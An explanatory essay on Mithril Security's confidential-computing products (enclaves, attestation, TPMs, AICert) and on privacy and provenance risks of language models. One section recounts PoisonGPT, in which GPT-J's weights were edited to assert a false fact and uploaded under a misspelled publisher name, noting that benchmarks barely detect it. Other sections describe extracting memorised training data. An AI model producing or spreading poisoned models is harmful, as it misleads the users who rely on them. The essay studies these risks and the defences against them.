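# Daniel Huynh and Mithril Security's case for confidential computing in trustworthy AI

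## How secure enclaves work and what Mithril Security built with them

Daniel Huynh, co-founder of the Paris start-up Mithril Security, argues that people who send data to an AI service should get technical proof of what happens to it, and people who use an AI model should get the same kind of proof of where it came from. He supplies that proof by running the AI on hardware that shuts out the machine's operator, with code that anyone can read.

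Huynh works in confidential computing, which protects data while a program is processing it by running the program in hardware that the operator can't look into. The field is older than Mithril and not specific to AI. Intel launched SGX, the processor feature behind Mithril's first product, in 2015, and Google, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and others founded the Confidential Computing Consortium in 2019, as Mithril Security's *Confidential Computing* recounts.

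Huynh came to the subject at Microsoft, where he worked in 2020 on privacy-enhancing technologies, methods that let a company compute on someone's data without seeing it. In *Our Journey To Democratize Confidential AI*, he recalls that he found these techniques fascinating but "often lost in obscure GitHub", and that he pitched a friend, Raphaël Millet, on making them usable. Millet, a consultant who helped banks adopt AI services, struggled to evaluate online products without either compromising the bank's security or paying for an installation on the bank's own machines. Mithril Security started in April 2021, with Millet as chief operating officer and Mehdi, a former colleague of Huynh's, as chief technology officer. It was later bought by H Company, another Paris start-up, which builds AI agents. Sifted's *Secretive AI startup H Company releases series of new agents* (2025) puts the purchase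 in 2024, while Dealroom's *H Company* dates it to May 2025.

### The gap that ordinary encryption leaves

Encryption routinely protects data "at rest", on a disk, and "in transit", on a network, but it doesn't ordinarily protect data in use. To transcribe a recording, a processor needs it unencrypted, and a normal machine also keeps the unencrypted recording in working memory during the job. Whoever controls the machine can read that memory. On a rented cloud server, this includes the cloud provider, which can inspect its customers' memory "without any restrictions", according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency. If the server belongs to an AI service, the company behind the service can usually read the data too.

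An enclave is an isolated environment whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. ANSSI describes three steps. First, the processor reads encrypted data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to that workload. The program then works on the decrypted data in isolation from everything else on the machine. Finally, the processor encrypts the result before writing it back to memory. The keys stay in the hardware, where even the operating system can't reach them, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

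Manufacturers have built secure enclaves in two main ways. Intel SGX creates an enclave for part of a program. The developer splits the program into a trusted part that runs inside the enclave and an untrusted part outside that handles disk and network access. This leaves little code to check, but makes existing software awkward to adapt. AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX instead encrypt the memory of a whole virtual computer, called a "confidential virtual machine". Existing software can run there unmodified, but the protected area then includes an entire operating system.

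*Confidential Computing Explained. Part 1* explains confidential computing through the example of a gold ring that is kept in a locked box and needs resizing. A jeweller has to open the box to do the work, so the owner has to trust him with the ring. A magician instead puts a sealed hat over the locked box. The box opens, the ring stretches and the box locks again under the hat, where the magician can't see. The analogy is a good one, but the owner now has to worry about whether the hat is really magic.

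### A hospital sends a voice note

Mithril's tutorials use a more practical example. Doctors in a hospital dictate notes in a rush and later need them in writing. A start-up has a suitable speech-to-text model, and the hospital has neither the expertise nor the time to build its own. The hospital can send the recording encrypted, but Mithril Security's *Security and privacy challenges* points out that the recording then sits unencrypted in the start-up's server memory before the model transcribes it. The hospital would probably refuse to send it, especially to a young company with little money for security. Mithril Security's *What is Confidential Computing?* proposes that the start-up put its speech model inside an enclave.

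From the hospital's side, though, an enclave and an ordinary server look the same: an internet address that accepts audio. Huynh, in *Confidential Computing Explained. Part 2*, raises two questions here. How can a customer know that the provider is using an enclave at all, and how can a customer know that the code inside has no backdoor? Remote attestation, a signed report from the hardware about which code is running, settles the first question and helps with the second. For the voice note it would go roughly like this:

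1. The start-up publishes the code of its transcription server together with that code's hash. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file; changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint.
2. The start-up's machine starts the enclave, and the processor hashes the code that goes into it.
3. The hospital's software (the "client") sends the enclave a random number as a challenge.
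4. The hardware produces a report containing the hash, the processor's model and firmware version, the challenge, and a fresh encryption key belonging to the enclave. It signs the report with a key held inside the chip, which the manufacturer has certified.
5. The client checks the signature back to the manufacturer, checks that the report contains its own challenge, and compares the hash with the published one. If anything fails to match, it stops, and no audio has left the hospital.
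6. The client sends the recording over a connection secured with the key from the report. Only the enclave can decrypt it. The transcript comes back the same way.

The challenge prevents anyone from replaying an old report, and the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) includes it in its outline of the protocol. Without the key in the report, a dishonest start-up could show the client a valid report from a real enclave and then send the audio to an ordinary server.

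In a real version of this example, the company Tramscribe used Mithril's software to run two models for clinicians in Britain's National Health Service, according to Mithril Security's *Mithril X Tramscribe*. One was OpenAI's speech model Whisper, and the other structured the notes.

### What a TPM does instead

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a component that records and signs measurements of the software a machine has loaded. It does not encrypt the machine's working memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium's table comparing TPMs with enclaves lists a TPM's data protection as "Keys only", meaning that it protects its own cryptographic keys but not the user's data.

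So the hospital can use a TPM to check that the start-up's machine booted the published software. If that software keeps no logs and gives administrators no way to log in, the recording is safe from anyone who has to go through the software. But someone who can access the memory by another route can read the recording unencrypted. Mithril accepted this weakness because large language models need graphics processors (GPUs), and when it began redesigning its system for them in 2023, no Nvidia GPU with confidential computing was available, as Millet explains in *Mithril Security Summer Update*.

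A TPM stores its measurements in registers, and the way it updates them is what makes the record hard to fake. While the machine is running, software can't simply write a value into one of the registers that record the boot. It can only extend the register, by this rule:

new value = hash(old value followed by new measurement)

The measurements form a chain that begins with a small "root of trust", which Red Hat's *Confidential computing primer* describes as measuring itself first. Each component then measures the next before handing over control.

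In a toy version, every measurement is a two-digit number and the "hash" is the remainder after dividing by 97. The register starts at 00, and the machine loads firmware, then a boot loader, then the AI server. The last column shows what happens when someone has tampered with the boot loader, changing its measurement from 58 to 59.

| Component | Measurement | Register, honest machine | Register, altered boot loader |
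| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware | 31 | 0031 → 31 | 0031 → 31 |
| Boot loader | 58 (altered: 59) | 3158 → 54 | 3159 → 55 |
| AI server | 20 | 5420 → 85 | 5520 → 88 |

The AI server is identical in both runs, but the final value is 88 instead of 85 because the changed boot loader alters everything computed after it. The final value also depends on the loading order, so loading the AI server before the boot loader would give 9. The altered boot loader can't conceal the change, because the firmware measured it before it ran.

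In the toy example, it could still lie about the next step. If it reports the AI server's measurement as 17, the register goes from 55 to the remainder of 5517, which is 85, the expected value, and this hides the tampering. The real rule uses a cryptographic hash because remainders are easy to work backwards. With a hash such as SHA-256, nobody knows a feasible way to find the false measurement that would bring the register back to the expected value.

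Mithril Security's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)*, part of the documentation for its BlindLlama system, describes how the company used this. Besides the usual boot measurements, the server adds hashes of its own code, the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the certificate that secures its connections, which does the job that the enclave's key did for the hospital. The TPM signs the register values, and the client checks the signing key, the signature and the values before it connects. For components that never change, the client compares the register with a known value. For those that can change, it replays a log of events and checks that the result matches the register.

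On a cloud server, the TPM is normally virtual (a vTPM), which means it is software that the cloud provider supplies. The user therefore has to trust the cloud provider, whereas an SGX user trusts Intel. At the time of that documentation, Microsoft's cloud, Azure, did not yet provide a signed endorsement of the vTPM's key, so even the provider's assurance was incomplete.

### Why the code has to be open

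Attestation identifies the code that is running but doesn't show that the code is any good. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) says of the technology in general that a system can pass attestation and still have vulnerabilities or backdoors. Huynh calls this "Garbage In, Garbage Out", since malicious code in a secure environment can still leak data. If the start-up in the example wrote a transcription server that secretly forwarded every recording to a data broker, published its hash, and ran it in a genuine enclave, the server would pass every check in the list above.

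A matching hash is therefore useful only if somebody has examined the code behind it, which is why Huynh ties enclaves to open source. The hospital, or an auditor it trusts, reads the source code, builds the program, and compares the resulting hash with the one in the report. This requires a "reproducible build", in which the same source produces exactly the same program each time. ANSSI asks cloud providers to make this possible for the parts they supply. The client software must also be reviewed, because a client that skipped the comparison would accept any server. In *How we protect user data*, Mithril Security asks for reviews of both server and client, and concedes that proving which code runs "is not the full picture".

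Most hospitals won't read the code themselves. They will rely on people who have, so the arrangement replaces trust in the start-up with trust in the chip's manufacturer and the reviewers. Mithril's first product, BlindAI, did get one outside review, an audit by Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi of the security company Quarkslab. Millet dates the audit to 2023 and reports that it found no vulnerabilities.

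Open code is also less useful for checking the model than for checking the server that runs it. A hash can identify a set of weights, but nobody can tell whether the weights are sound by reading billions of numbers. Mithril's AICert addresses this problem by linking weights to the code and data that produced them.

### The products

Mithril often changed direction and hardware. BlindAI ran small models on Intel processors. Huynh wrote in *Announcing Blindbox, a Secure Infrastructure Tooling to Deploy LLMs* that it was secure but too slow and too restrictive for software vendors. BlindBox let vendors wrap almost any existing application, and BlindLlama added GPUs. BastionLab was for customers such as a hospital that wants outside researchers to analyse its records. It limited the operations researchers could run and applied differential privacy, which adds noise to results so that they reveal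 little about any one patient. AIGovTool instead protects a model's weights from the customer, using an enclave on the customer's machine. Mithril built it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a demonstration in which the model's owner could set a quota of queries and cut off the model altogether by shutting down a server.

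BlindChat is the name of two different programs. Huynh's *Introducing BlindChat Local* presents a chatbot that runs entirely in the user's browser. The browser downloads a small model, LaMini-Flan-T5-783M, and conversations stay on the device, so there is no enclave and no server to attest. The later BlindChat used BlindLlama to run Meta's much larger Llama 2 70B on a remote server. Millet's *BlindChat* describes this version's protection as a "custom software enclave" made from vTPMs, isolated containers and a minimal operating system. Unlike an SGX enclave, it had no hardware encryption of working memory.

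Some of the dates below are approximate. The dates for BlindAI, BlindBox and AIGovTool are the months when Mithril created their code repositories, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. The date for the server version of BlindChat comes from the launch site Product Hunt. AICert existed as a prototype in 2023, but RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* still listed it in August 2025 as under development and unfit for production use.

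| Product | Date | Hardware | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlindAI | February 2022 | Intel SGX; later also Amazon's Nitro Enclaves | Run small AI models on data the operator can't see |
| BastionLab | About late 2022 | None named in Huynh's account | Let outsiders analyse sensitive data under privacy limits |
| BlindBox | April 2023 | AMD SEV-SNP, on Azure | Put existing applications in confidential containers |
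| AIGovTool | July 2023 | Intel SGX | Lease out a model with a usage quota and an off-switch |
| BlindLlama | By September 2023 | GPUs with vTPMs; no encrypted memory | Serve large language models to remote users |
| BlindChat Local | September 2023 | The user's own device; no enclave | Chatbot inside the browser |
| BlindChat (server) | November 2023 | Same as BlindLlama | Chatbot on a remote server |
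| AICert | 2023 (prototype) | TPMs | Certify which code and data produced a model |

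## The argument that AI providers should be unable to read users' data

Huynh got the idea for Mithril from a data leak he heard about during his internship at Microsoft. In AI Time Journal's *Building and Leading a Privacy-First Startup*, he recalls that a major health company had leaked data because of a security breach at one of its partners. He saw no point in shaming the partner, since this can happen to anyone who works with an outside firm, but he wondered whether the partner could have done its job without seeing the data.

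AI services raise the same problem, because customers have to send them data. Huynh argues that a company with confidential data has two bad options. It can use an outside AI service and give up control over what happens to the data. Or it can run a model on infrastructure it controls, which is expensive and slow, ties up engineers, and stops non-technical staff from trying outside services on their own.

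TechHQ's *Machine Learning* reports that companies with sensitive data usually bought their own hardware or sent only harmless data to the cloud. Huynh offers enclaves as a third option, in which the customer uses a remote service as usual but the service's own administrators can't read the data. He presented BlindAI in these terms at the Open Source Summit Europe in 2022. With BlindAI, companies could send their sensitive data to the cloud too. The AI company also had its own reason to want an enclave, because it would hide the company's model from the cloud provider.

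In *Mithril Security is supported by OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant to build Confidential AI*, Huynh writes that even when providers make strong privacy claims, users have "no real way to know or control" what protects their data. An honest provider can still hire a malicious administrator, suffer a break-in or change its policy. If the provider can't read the data, the customer doesn't have to predict whether any of this will happen. This is the most persuasive part of Huynh's case, because it applies to well-run companies as much as to careless ones.

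### Input privacy and output privacy

Huynh divides the risk into two parts, using terms from *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, a 2020 paper by Trask and colleagues. Input privacy means keeping the data sent to an AI service hidden from whoever runs it. Output privacy means preventing a model's answers from revealing its training data.

His example in *Privacy Risks of LLM Fine-Tuning* is a bank that wants a chatbot to help customers with their accounts. Rather than build a model from scratch, the bank goes to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which sets aside a copy of its model. The bank uploads past conversations between customers and staff, and the provider fine-tunes the model on them, training it further so that it learns the bank's policies and procedures. Customers then start asking the chatbot questions.

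The provider now holds the old conversations and receives the live questions, so a rogue administrator or an intruder could read both. This is a failure of input privacy, and Huynh acknowledges that any outside software supplier poses the same risk. The output problem arises because the model's weights now carry traces of the old conversations. Someone who types "My credit card number is" might get a real customer's number back, even if they are an ordinary customer with no bad intentions and the provider has done everything right. Huynh holds the bank responsible for this kind of leak because it chose the training data and opened the model to the public.

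Huynh's evidence on input privacy is a 2023 bug in an open-source library that let some ChatGPT users see titles from other people's chat histories, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because of it. But an enclave wouldn't necessarily have prevented this. It shuts out the operator, but the software inside still handles every user's data unencrypted and can still mix up two users. Encrypting each user's history with a key that only that user holds would have helped. In *Deep dive*, another version of the article, Huynh also concedes that OpenAI had so far suffered no data exposure from an outside attack. His case on input privacy therefore rested mostly on what could go wrong at a provider.

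### How much a model memorises

Huynh has more evidence on output privacy. He cites *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, which found that GPT-J, an open language model, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Mithril then tested StarCoder, an open model for writing code, and Huynh reports that it had memorised 8% of the samples in the test.

StarCoder suited the test because its developers, the BigCode project, had published its training data, a collection of openly licensed code called The Stack. Mithril describes the method in *StarCoder Memorization Experiment Highlights Privacy Risks of Fine-Tuning On Code*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face:

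1. Mithril took 1,536 samples from The Stack.
2. It cut off each sample after the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave StarCoder only that opening.
3. StarCoder continued the text, always choosing the most likely next token.
4. Mithril compared the result with the original using BLEU, a similarity score from 0 to 1 that comes from machine translation. It counted a sample as memorised if the score was above 0.75.

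The result was 7.6%, or about 117 samples, which Mithril rounded up to "at least 8%".

The scoring matters more than the rounding. Mithril also built an online demo. A copy of its code, *StarCoder Memorization Checker*, scores the prompt together with the continuation. One of the demo's three examples of high memorisation is a six-line file for the web framework Django. Fifty tokens cover most of that file, so StarCoder would get a high score largely for text that the demo had just given it. Another example is a solution to a short programming exercise that many programmers would write in much the same way. If the experiment used the demo's scoring, 7.6% overstates what StarCoder reproduced from memory. The test also used public code from StarCoder's original training, so it is only indirect evidence about secrets in a company's fine-tuning data.

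An experiment by Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, is closer to the bank's situation. They fine-tuned four small language models on data that included 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between 1 and 50 times. They simulated an attacker who can query the model and knows the text just before the address or number, but has no other access. The table gives the lowest number of repetitions at which the attacker recovered at least half of the items.

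| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With clipping | With clipping and noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | Not reached |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | Not reached |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | Not reached |
| VaultGemma 1B | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

Clipping limits how far any single training example can move the model's weights. The standard way to train with differential privacy combines clipping and noise. VaultGemma's developers used differential privacy in its original training, which may be why it held up even under ordinary fine-tuning.

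So if a customer's phone number appeared in ten of the bank's old conversations, an attacker might well recover it from some models. But Huynh's claim that the credit card leak is "very likely if no precautions are taken" is stronger than these results support. The attacker in the experiment knew the exact words before each secret, whereas "My credit card number is" could precede any customer's number. The researchers had also trained the models to pick out personal data from text, which made leaks easier to trigger.

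The causes of memorisation are still in dispute. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that how often personal details appeared in the training data poorly predicted whether a model would memorise them. *TRAP* (2026) gives more weight to overlong training, small data sets and high learning rates. Huynh wrote that bigger models memorise more, but *TRAP* found no consistent effect of size in fine-tuning when training stopped at the model's best performance on held-out data. A bank that fine-tuned carefully could therefore avoid some of the risk without special hardware.

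### The Samsung case

Huynh's main real-world example of an output leak involves Samsung. In his account, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, it advised users not to share sensitive information because it would use their requests to improve the model. Some Samsung employees sent ChatGPT confidential source code anyway. Huynh says the model memorised the code in later training, and outsiders, "potentially competitors", got ChatGPT to output it.

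Huynh doesn't support the last step, that someone extracted Samsung's code from ChatGPT. He writes that it "reportedly" happened and names no source, and Mithril's StarCoder post then repeats the claim as fact. When employees paste code into ChatGPT, their company has already lost input privacy, because OpenAI has the code. An output leak would also have required OpenAI to train on the code, the model to memorise it, and an outsider to find a prompt that brought it out and recognise the result as Samsung's. Huynh gives no prompt, output or witness. The case does illustrate the danger of staff sending secrets to an outside company.

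If the story were true, it would support the case for enclaves better than the bank example does. OpenAI couldn't have trained on code it couldn't read, so protecting the input would also have prevented the output leak. The bank doesn't get this benefit, because it wants the model to learn from its conversations.

### What an enclave leaves open

Suppose the bank's provider does both the fine-tuning and the answering inside an enclave. As long as the hardware is secure, the provider's staff can't read the old conversations or the new questions. But a customer who types "My credit card number is" still gets someone else's number, because the enclave encrypts the model's answer but doesn't change its content.

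Huynh accepts that output privacy needs other tools. He suggests controlling who may query which model, but admits that this works only for models used inside a company, so a chatbot for customers remains exposed. In its StarCoder post, Mithril is also sceptical of filters that remove personal details before the data reaches a model. If a filter changes the name in "Daniel is a blind man with one foot living in Minnesota", the other details still point to him. For proprietary code, there is no obvious list of words to remove.

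Huynh tried to cover both risks with BastionAI, which he presented at a PyData conference in December 2022. According to PyData's *Daniel Huynh* page, BastionAI trained models inside an enclave using differential privacy, and he had first results from fine-tuning BERT, a small language model, to recognise spam text messages. The enclave protected the data from the operator, and differential privacy protected it from people who would later query the model.

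Differential privacy has an exact definition. Take two data sets, D and D′, that differ in one training example. A training method M satisfies it, with parameters ε and δ, if for every set S of possible resulting models

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, the finished model is almost as likely to have come from data without a given example, so the model can't reveal much about that example. Noor and colleagues used ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001. Since e⁵ is about 148, one example could make a given result up to 148 times as likely, which is a weak formal guarantee. It is weaker still for a phone number that appears in fifty examples. In practice, their attacker recovered nothing from any of the four models, even at fifty repetitions. Differential privacy did make the models somewhat less useful, by an amount that varied between them. For models that write code, *Towards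 Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that it reduced memorisation without making them significantly worse at the task.

These results support BastionAI's design, but Mithril couldn't turn the idea into a business. Its BastionLab tool let outsiders analyse sensitive records. Every operation in it needed its own differentially private version, which Huynh says made the software very complex. Few customers wanted to share data with outsiders anyway.

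### Promises, self-hosting and encrypted computation

The simplest alternative to an enclave is a contract in which the provider promises not to read, keep or train on the customer's data. A contract works with any model, doesn't slow anything down, and gives the customer grounds to sue if the provider breaks it. But the customer usually can't tell whether the provider is keeping the promise, and the provider may later change its policy or be sold.

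Self-hosting removes the outside AI provider. It gives strong input privacy if the company runs its own machines well, but it doesn't protect output privacy once customers can query the model. It also works only for models whose weights a company can obtain. Companies can't self-host GPT-4 because OpenAI doesn't release its weights, and GPT-4 is the example Huynh's grant announcement uses of a model that people could use through an enclave.

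A more ambitious alternative is homomorphic encryption, which Huynh studied at Microsoft. It lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, so the user doesn't have to trust the chip, but it is slow. *OpenPcc* (2026) gives a speed of about 0.2 tokens per second for THOR, a system that runs language models this way on GPUs. At that rate, a 300-token answer takes 25 minutes. Secure multi-party computation instead splits the data between servers that must not collude. One system that uses it, SPRINT, requires the provider to fine-tune a model before serving it.

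Enclaves are much faster because the processor inside works on unencrypted data. There is still some slowdown, which Huynh put at "x2" in the AI Time Journal interview for running MobileNet, a small image-recognition model, on Mithril's server.

The slowdown for large language models is now far smaller. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, measured it in 2025 on Nvidia's H100, the first GPU to support confidential computing. In their set-up, data is encrypted whenever it passes between the main processor and the GPU. A large model does more computing for each transfer, so it loses proportionally less time. When the server handled 4 to 16 requests at once, which is typical for chat, a 3-billion-parameter model ran about 28.5% slower and an 8-billion-parameter model about 4.6% slower. A 32-billion-parameter model handled an average of 0.3% fewer queries per second across batch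 sizes.

Attestation also added two to six seconds at the start of each chat, and the overhead rose significantly when the server processed 32 or more requests together, as providers do for bulk work. Users of the demonstration still had to trust Microsoft's cloud. Even so, poor speed is no longer a good reason to reject enclaves for a chatbot that runs on a large model, though it was one of Huynh's reasons for abandoning BlindAI.

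### Weak demand, then adoption by larger firms

By the time of those measurements, Huynh had moved Mithril's resources to LaVague, a program that turned plain-language instructions into code for operating a web browser. He wrote it at a hackathon in early March 2024, and after he released it, it reached the top of the programmers' forum Hacker News. He made the change after what he called a very short exchange with his team. He wrote that the focus on enclaves had "not borne the fruits we hoped for", although work with partners such as the Future of Life Institute continued.

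H Company bought Mithril for its security expertise and its people rather than for LaVague, according to H's chief executive, Charles Kantor. He told Sifted that web automation "was not our angle" and that H's products didn't use the technology. The French Tech Journal's *La Machine #29* (2025), by contrast, reported that H had bought Mithril to strengthen its work on AI agents. Sifted had spoken to the buyer, so its date of 2024 for the purchase is also more credible than Dealroom's May 2025.

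Mithril's failure to find a market is poor evidence against Huynh's argument, because much larger companies have since taken up the same idea. *OpenPcc* describes three of their designs. Apple's Private Cloud Compute serves consumers on a large scale by running the cloud side of Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices. Google has built a service called Private AI Compute. Anthropic has published a high-level design for answering queries inside an enclave, but no implementation that others could deploy. Apple's users get this protection in a product they already have, while Mithril had to persuade companies to adopt a new supplier for it.

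None of the three meets Huynh's full standard, which requires open code as well as secure hardware. *OpenPcc*, which presents a competing open-source system, reports that Apple publishes the software images its servers run for outsiders to inspect, but only part of the source code and build process. Google and Anthropic publish neither the programs nor their source. Apple also designs the chips and certifies them itself, so a user who wants proof that Apple can't read a prompt still has to trust Apple's claims about the hardware.

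## The argument that open source alone cannot show where a model came from

Attestation can show a user which software a server is running, but someone may have tampered with the model before it reached the server. Huynh and his colleague Jade Hardouin demonstrated this kind of tampering in *PoisonGPT* in 2023. They took GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and used a published editing technique to change one fact in its weights. The altered model said that Yuri Gagarin was the first person to set foot on the moon, but answered other questions as before. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h", and asked readers to imagine a school that downloads it to build a history tutor.

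Huynh and Hardouin report that standard benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. They give a result for only one benchmark, ToxiGen, on which the original and altered models differed by only 0.1% in accuracy. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because ToxiGen tests how models handle toxic statements about minority groups, and nobody would expect it to catch a wrong answer about the moon landing. A tester could have exposed the edit with one history question, but would have to know which question to ask, and a real attacker wouldn't reveal that.

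Hugging Face disabled the model's page after Mithril publicly admitted that the model was malicious. Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but hadn't mentioned the upload. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Huynh said the model was "mostly an educational example with little impact" but accepted that more coordination would have been useful.

### What a signature would have caught

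Huynh and Hardouin concede that the misspelled name is easy to defend against. It works only if a user overlooks the missing letter, since Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to EleutherAI's own page. The edited weights would be a problem even if everyone read names carefully, because a dishonest employee at a respected publisher, or an unknown publisher using its own name, could still release a poisoned model.

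Cryptographic signing lets users check who published a model. The publisher hashes the model's files and signs the result, and the user's software checks the signature and the signer's identity. When Google proposed this in 2023, it used PoisonGPT as an example of an altered model that would either fail the check or be traceable to its signer. In April 2025, Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a signing library, developed with Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer through the Open Source Security Foundation. Developers can sign with an existing online identity instead of managing a long-lived key, and a public log records the signatures.

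Signing would have been enough to defend against PoisonGPT as Mithril carried it out. EleutherAI's original was public, so anyone who compared the two sets of files would have seen that they differed. The demonstration is therefore a better argument for signing than for AICert, the more ambitious tool Mithril used it to promote.

However, a signature shows who published a model, not how they made it. If an EleutherAI employee had edited the weights before EleutherAI signed them, the signature would still have been valid. Google says its guarantee assumes a trustworthy training system. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) extends the method to data sets, so that one signed file can cover a model and the data that came with it. But users still have only the publisher's word that it trained the model on that data.

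### Alice, Bob and the "non-falsifiable" claim

Publishing the code and data seems to solve this, since anyone could then repeat the training. Huynh and Hardouin, in *Open Source Is Crucial for AI Transparency but Needs More Tooling*, argue that it doesn't:

1. Alice publishes a model M and says that she produced it by running code C on data D.
2. Bob can't confirm this by inspecting M, so he runs C on D himself.
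3. If he gets exactly M, he can believe her, because a different program or data set would almost never produce the same billions of numbers. He can then judge M by examining C and D.
4. In practice he won't get exactly M, because training involves random choices and GPUs add variations of their own.
5. He may not be able to afford the attempt anyway. Huynh and Hardouin put the cost of reproducing Llama 65B, one of Meta's models, at $5 million.
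6. A mismatch therefore tells Bob nothing, since he would get one whether Alice was honest or lying.

Huynh and Mithril Security conclude that claims about a model's provenance are "non-falsifiable". An honest developer can't prove that it trained its model without copyrighted books, and a dishonest one can claim to have used a clean data set that it never used.

Alice could publish the starting point of her random number generator, which would make the random choices repeatable. The variations from GPUs are harder to remove because they come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits a long sum into thousands of parts and combines them in an order that depends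 on the hardware, so two runs can gradually diverge even if nobody cheats.

Still, "non-falsifiable" is too strong, because the same article describes two checks that could prove Alice wrong. Both come from *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) and require Alice to hand over her checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training.

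In the first check, Bob retrains only a short segment. He starts from one of Alice's checkpoints, W₁, trains on the data that she says came next, and compares his result, W′, with her next checkpoint, W₂:

error = distance(W′, W₂) ÷ average of distance(W₁, W′) and distance(W₁, W₂)

If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.5 apart, the error is 0.05, which rounding might explain. If Alice actually used different data, Bob should end up much further from her checkpoint.

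The other check looks for memorised data. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. Bob measures how much better each checkpoint predicts a sample of Alice's data than text she didn't use. If this gap doesn't jump at the checkpoint where she says she used a batch, she probably didn't use it. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 and the Pythia models. Their checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for the original training.

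So Bob can refute Alice if she says she trained on Wikipedia but used something else, though he has much less chance if she did use Wikipedia and hides a few extra data points by saying she used nothing else. Choi and colleagues write that any check that takes much less computation than full retraining is "near certain" to miss a difference of a few data points. Huynh and Hardouin acknowledge this limit, which is their best reason for turning to hardware.

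Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) quantify the problem in *ReplayAudit*. If a training run has 200 steps and Bob picks 10 at random, he has a 5% chance of picking the one step that Alice altered. If she altered ten steps, his chance of picking at least one is about 41%.

### Training that anyone can repeat exactly

Later work has also weakened the claim that Bob can't get exactly M. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer records which way certain numbers were rounded, and an auditor with a different type of GPU follows the record and gets identical results. The experiments covered GPT-2 and the image model ResNet-50.

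Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, went further and trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model so that anyone can replay any training step, bit for bit, on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. Their software forces every type of hardware to add numbers in the same order. They published the data, the code, a hash for each step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. The run had 80,957 steps, too many for one person to replay on a single machine, so they propose that many volunteers each check a few.

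Training this way cost about five times as much as it would have with standard, optimised software. Donaghy and colleagues could afford to train on only about a tenth as much data as was used for a comparable open model, OLMo 2 1B, and their model performs worse on benchmarks. Exact replay of fine-tuning is cheaper. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Preparing for the replay slowed the original training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, and the auditor needed matching hardware.

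Huynh and Hardouin were therefore right about the models people were using in 2023. Donaghy and colleagues say that no earlier open-source language model was provably reproducible. But developers' training choices caused this, and a developer who wants to be checked can now train reproducibly. The cost objection has held up better, because replaying a whole run still takes at least as much computing as the run itself.

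### How AICert replaces the repeat run

AICert makes a signed record of the original run so that nobody has to repeat it. Suppose Alice wants to fine-tune TinyLlama, a small open model, on 2,000 example instructions, as in the sample configuration in Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023). She specifies the exact versions of the model and the data. According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, AICert then starts a cloud machine from a fixed disk image, and a TPM records the software as it loads. Next, AICert downloads the base model and the data, hashes them, and adds the hashes to the TPM's record.

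The training program runs in a container with no outside connection, so it can't fetch anything that isn't in the record. When training finishes, AICert hashes the new weights and adds the hash to the record. The TPM signs the record, and Alice can publish it with her model.

Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* explains that Bob's software checks the signature and the machine's software automatically, but he has to compare the hashes of the inputs and the final weights himself. If Alice secretly used another data set, the input hash won't match the data set she named. If she edited the weights afterwards, the output hash won't match them. Bob never repeats the training, so random variation doesn't matter and he doesn't have to spend $5 million. Mithril also says that AICert doesn't slow the training down. This is a neat answer to the Alice and Bob problem and much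 cheaper than exact replay, provided that nobody can forge the TPM's signature.

It has several limits:

- AICert covers only fine-tuning. TinyLlama's original training is outside the record, so if TinyLlama already contained a hidden flaw, Alice's record would be accurate and her model might still be flawed.
- It doesn't keep the training data secret, and the 2024 version worked only with data that was publicly available online.
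- Bob has to trust the cloud provider, as BlindLlama's users do, and someone has to inspect AICert's own code.
- It records the start and the end of a run but little in between. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, credit it with strong protection of the platform but only "coarse runtime visibility".

AICert doesn't examine the code or data. Huynh and Hardouin want the public to do this. They suggest that if the data is confidential, a trusted auditor, such as a regulator, could inspect it and sign a report approving a particular set of weights. They point out that users of an online service would then need proof that the service runs the approved weights. Mithril's BlindLlama could provide that proof, since its TPM record includes a hash of the weights it serves.

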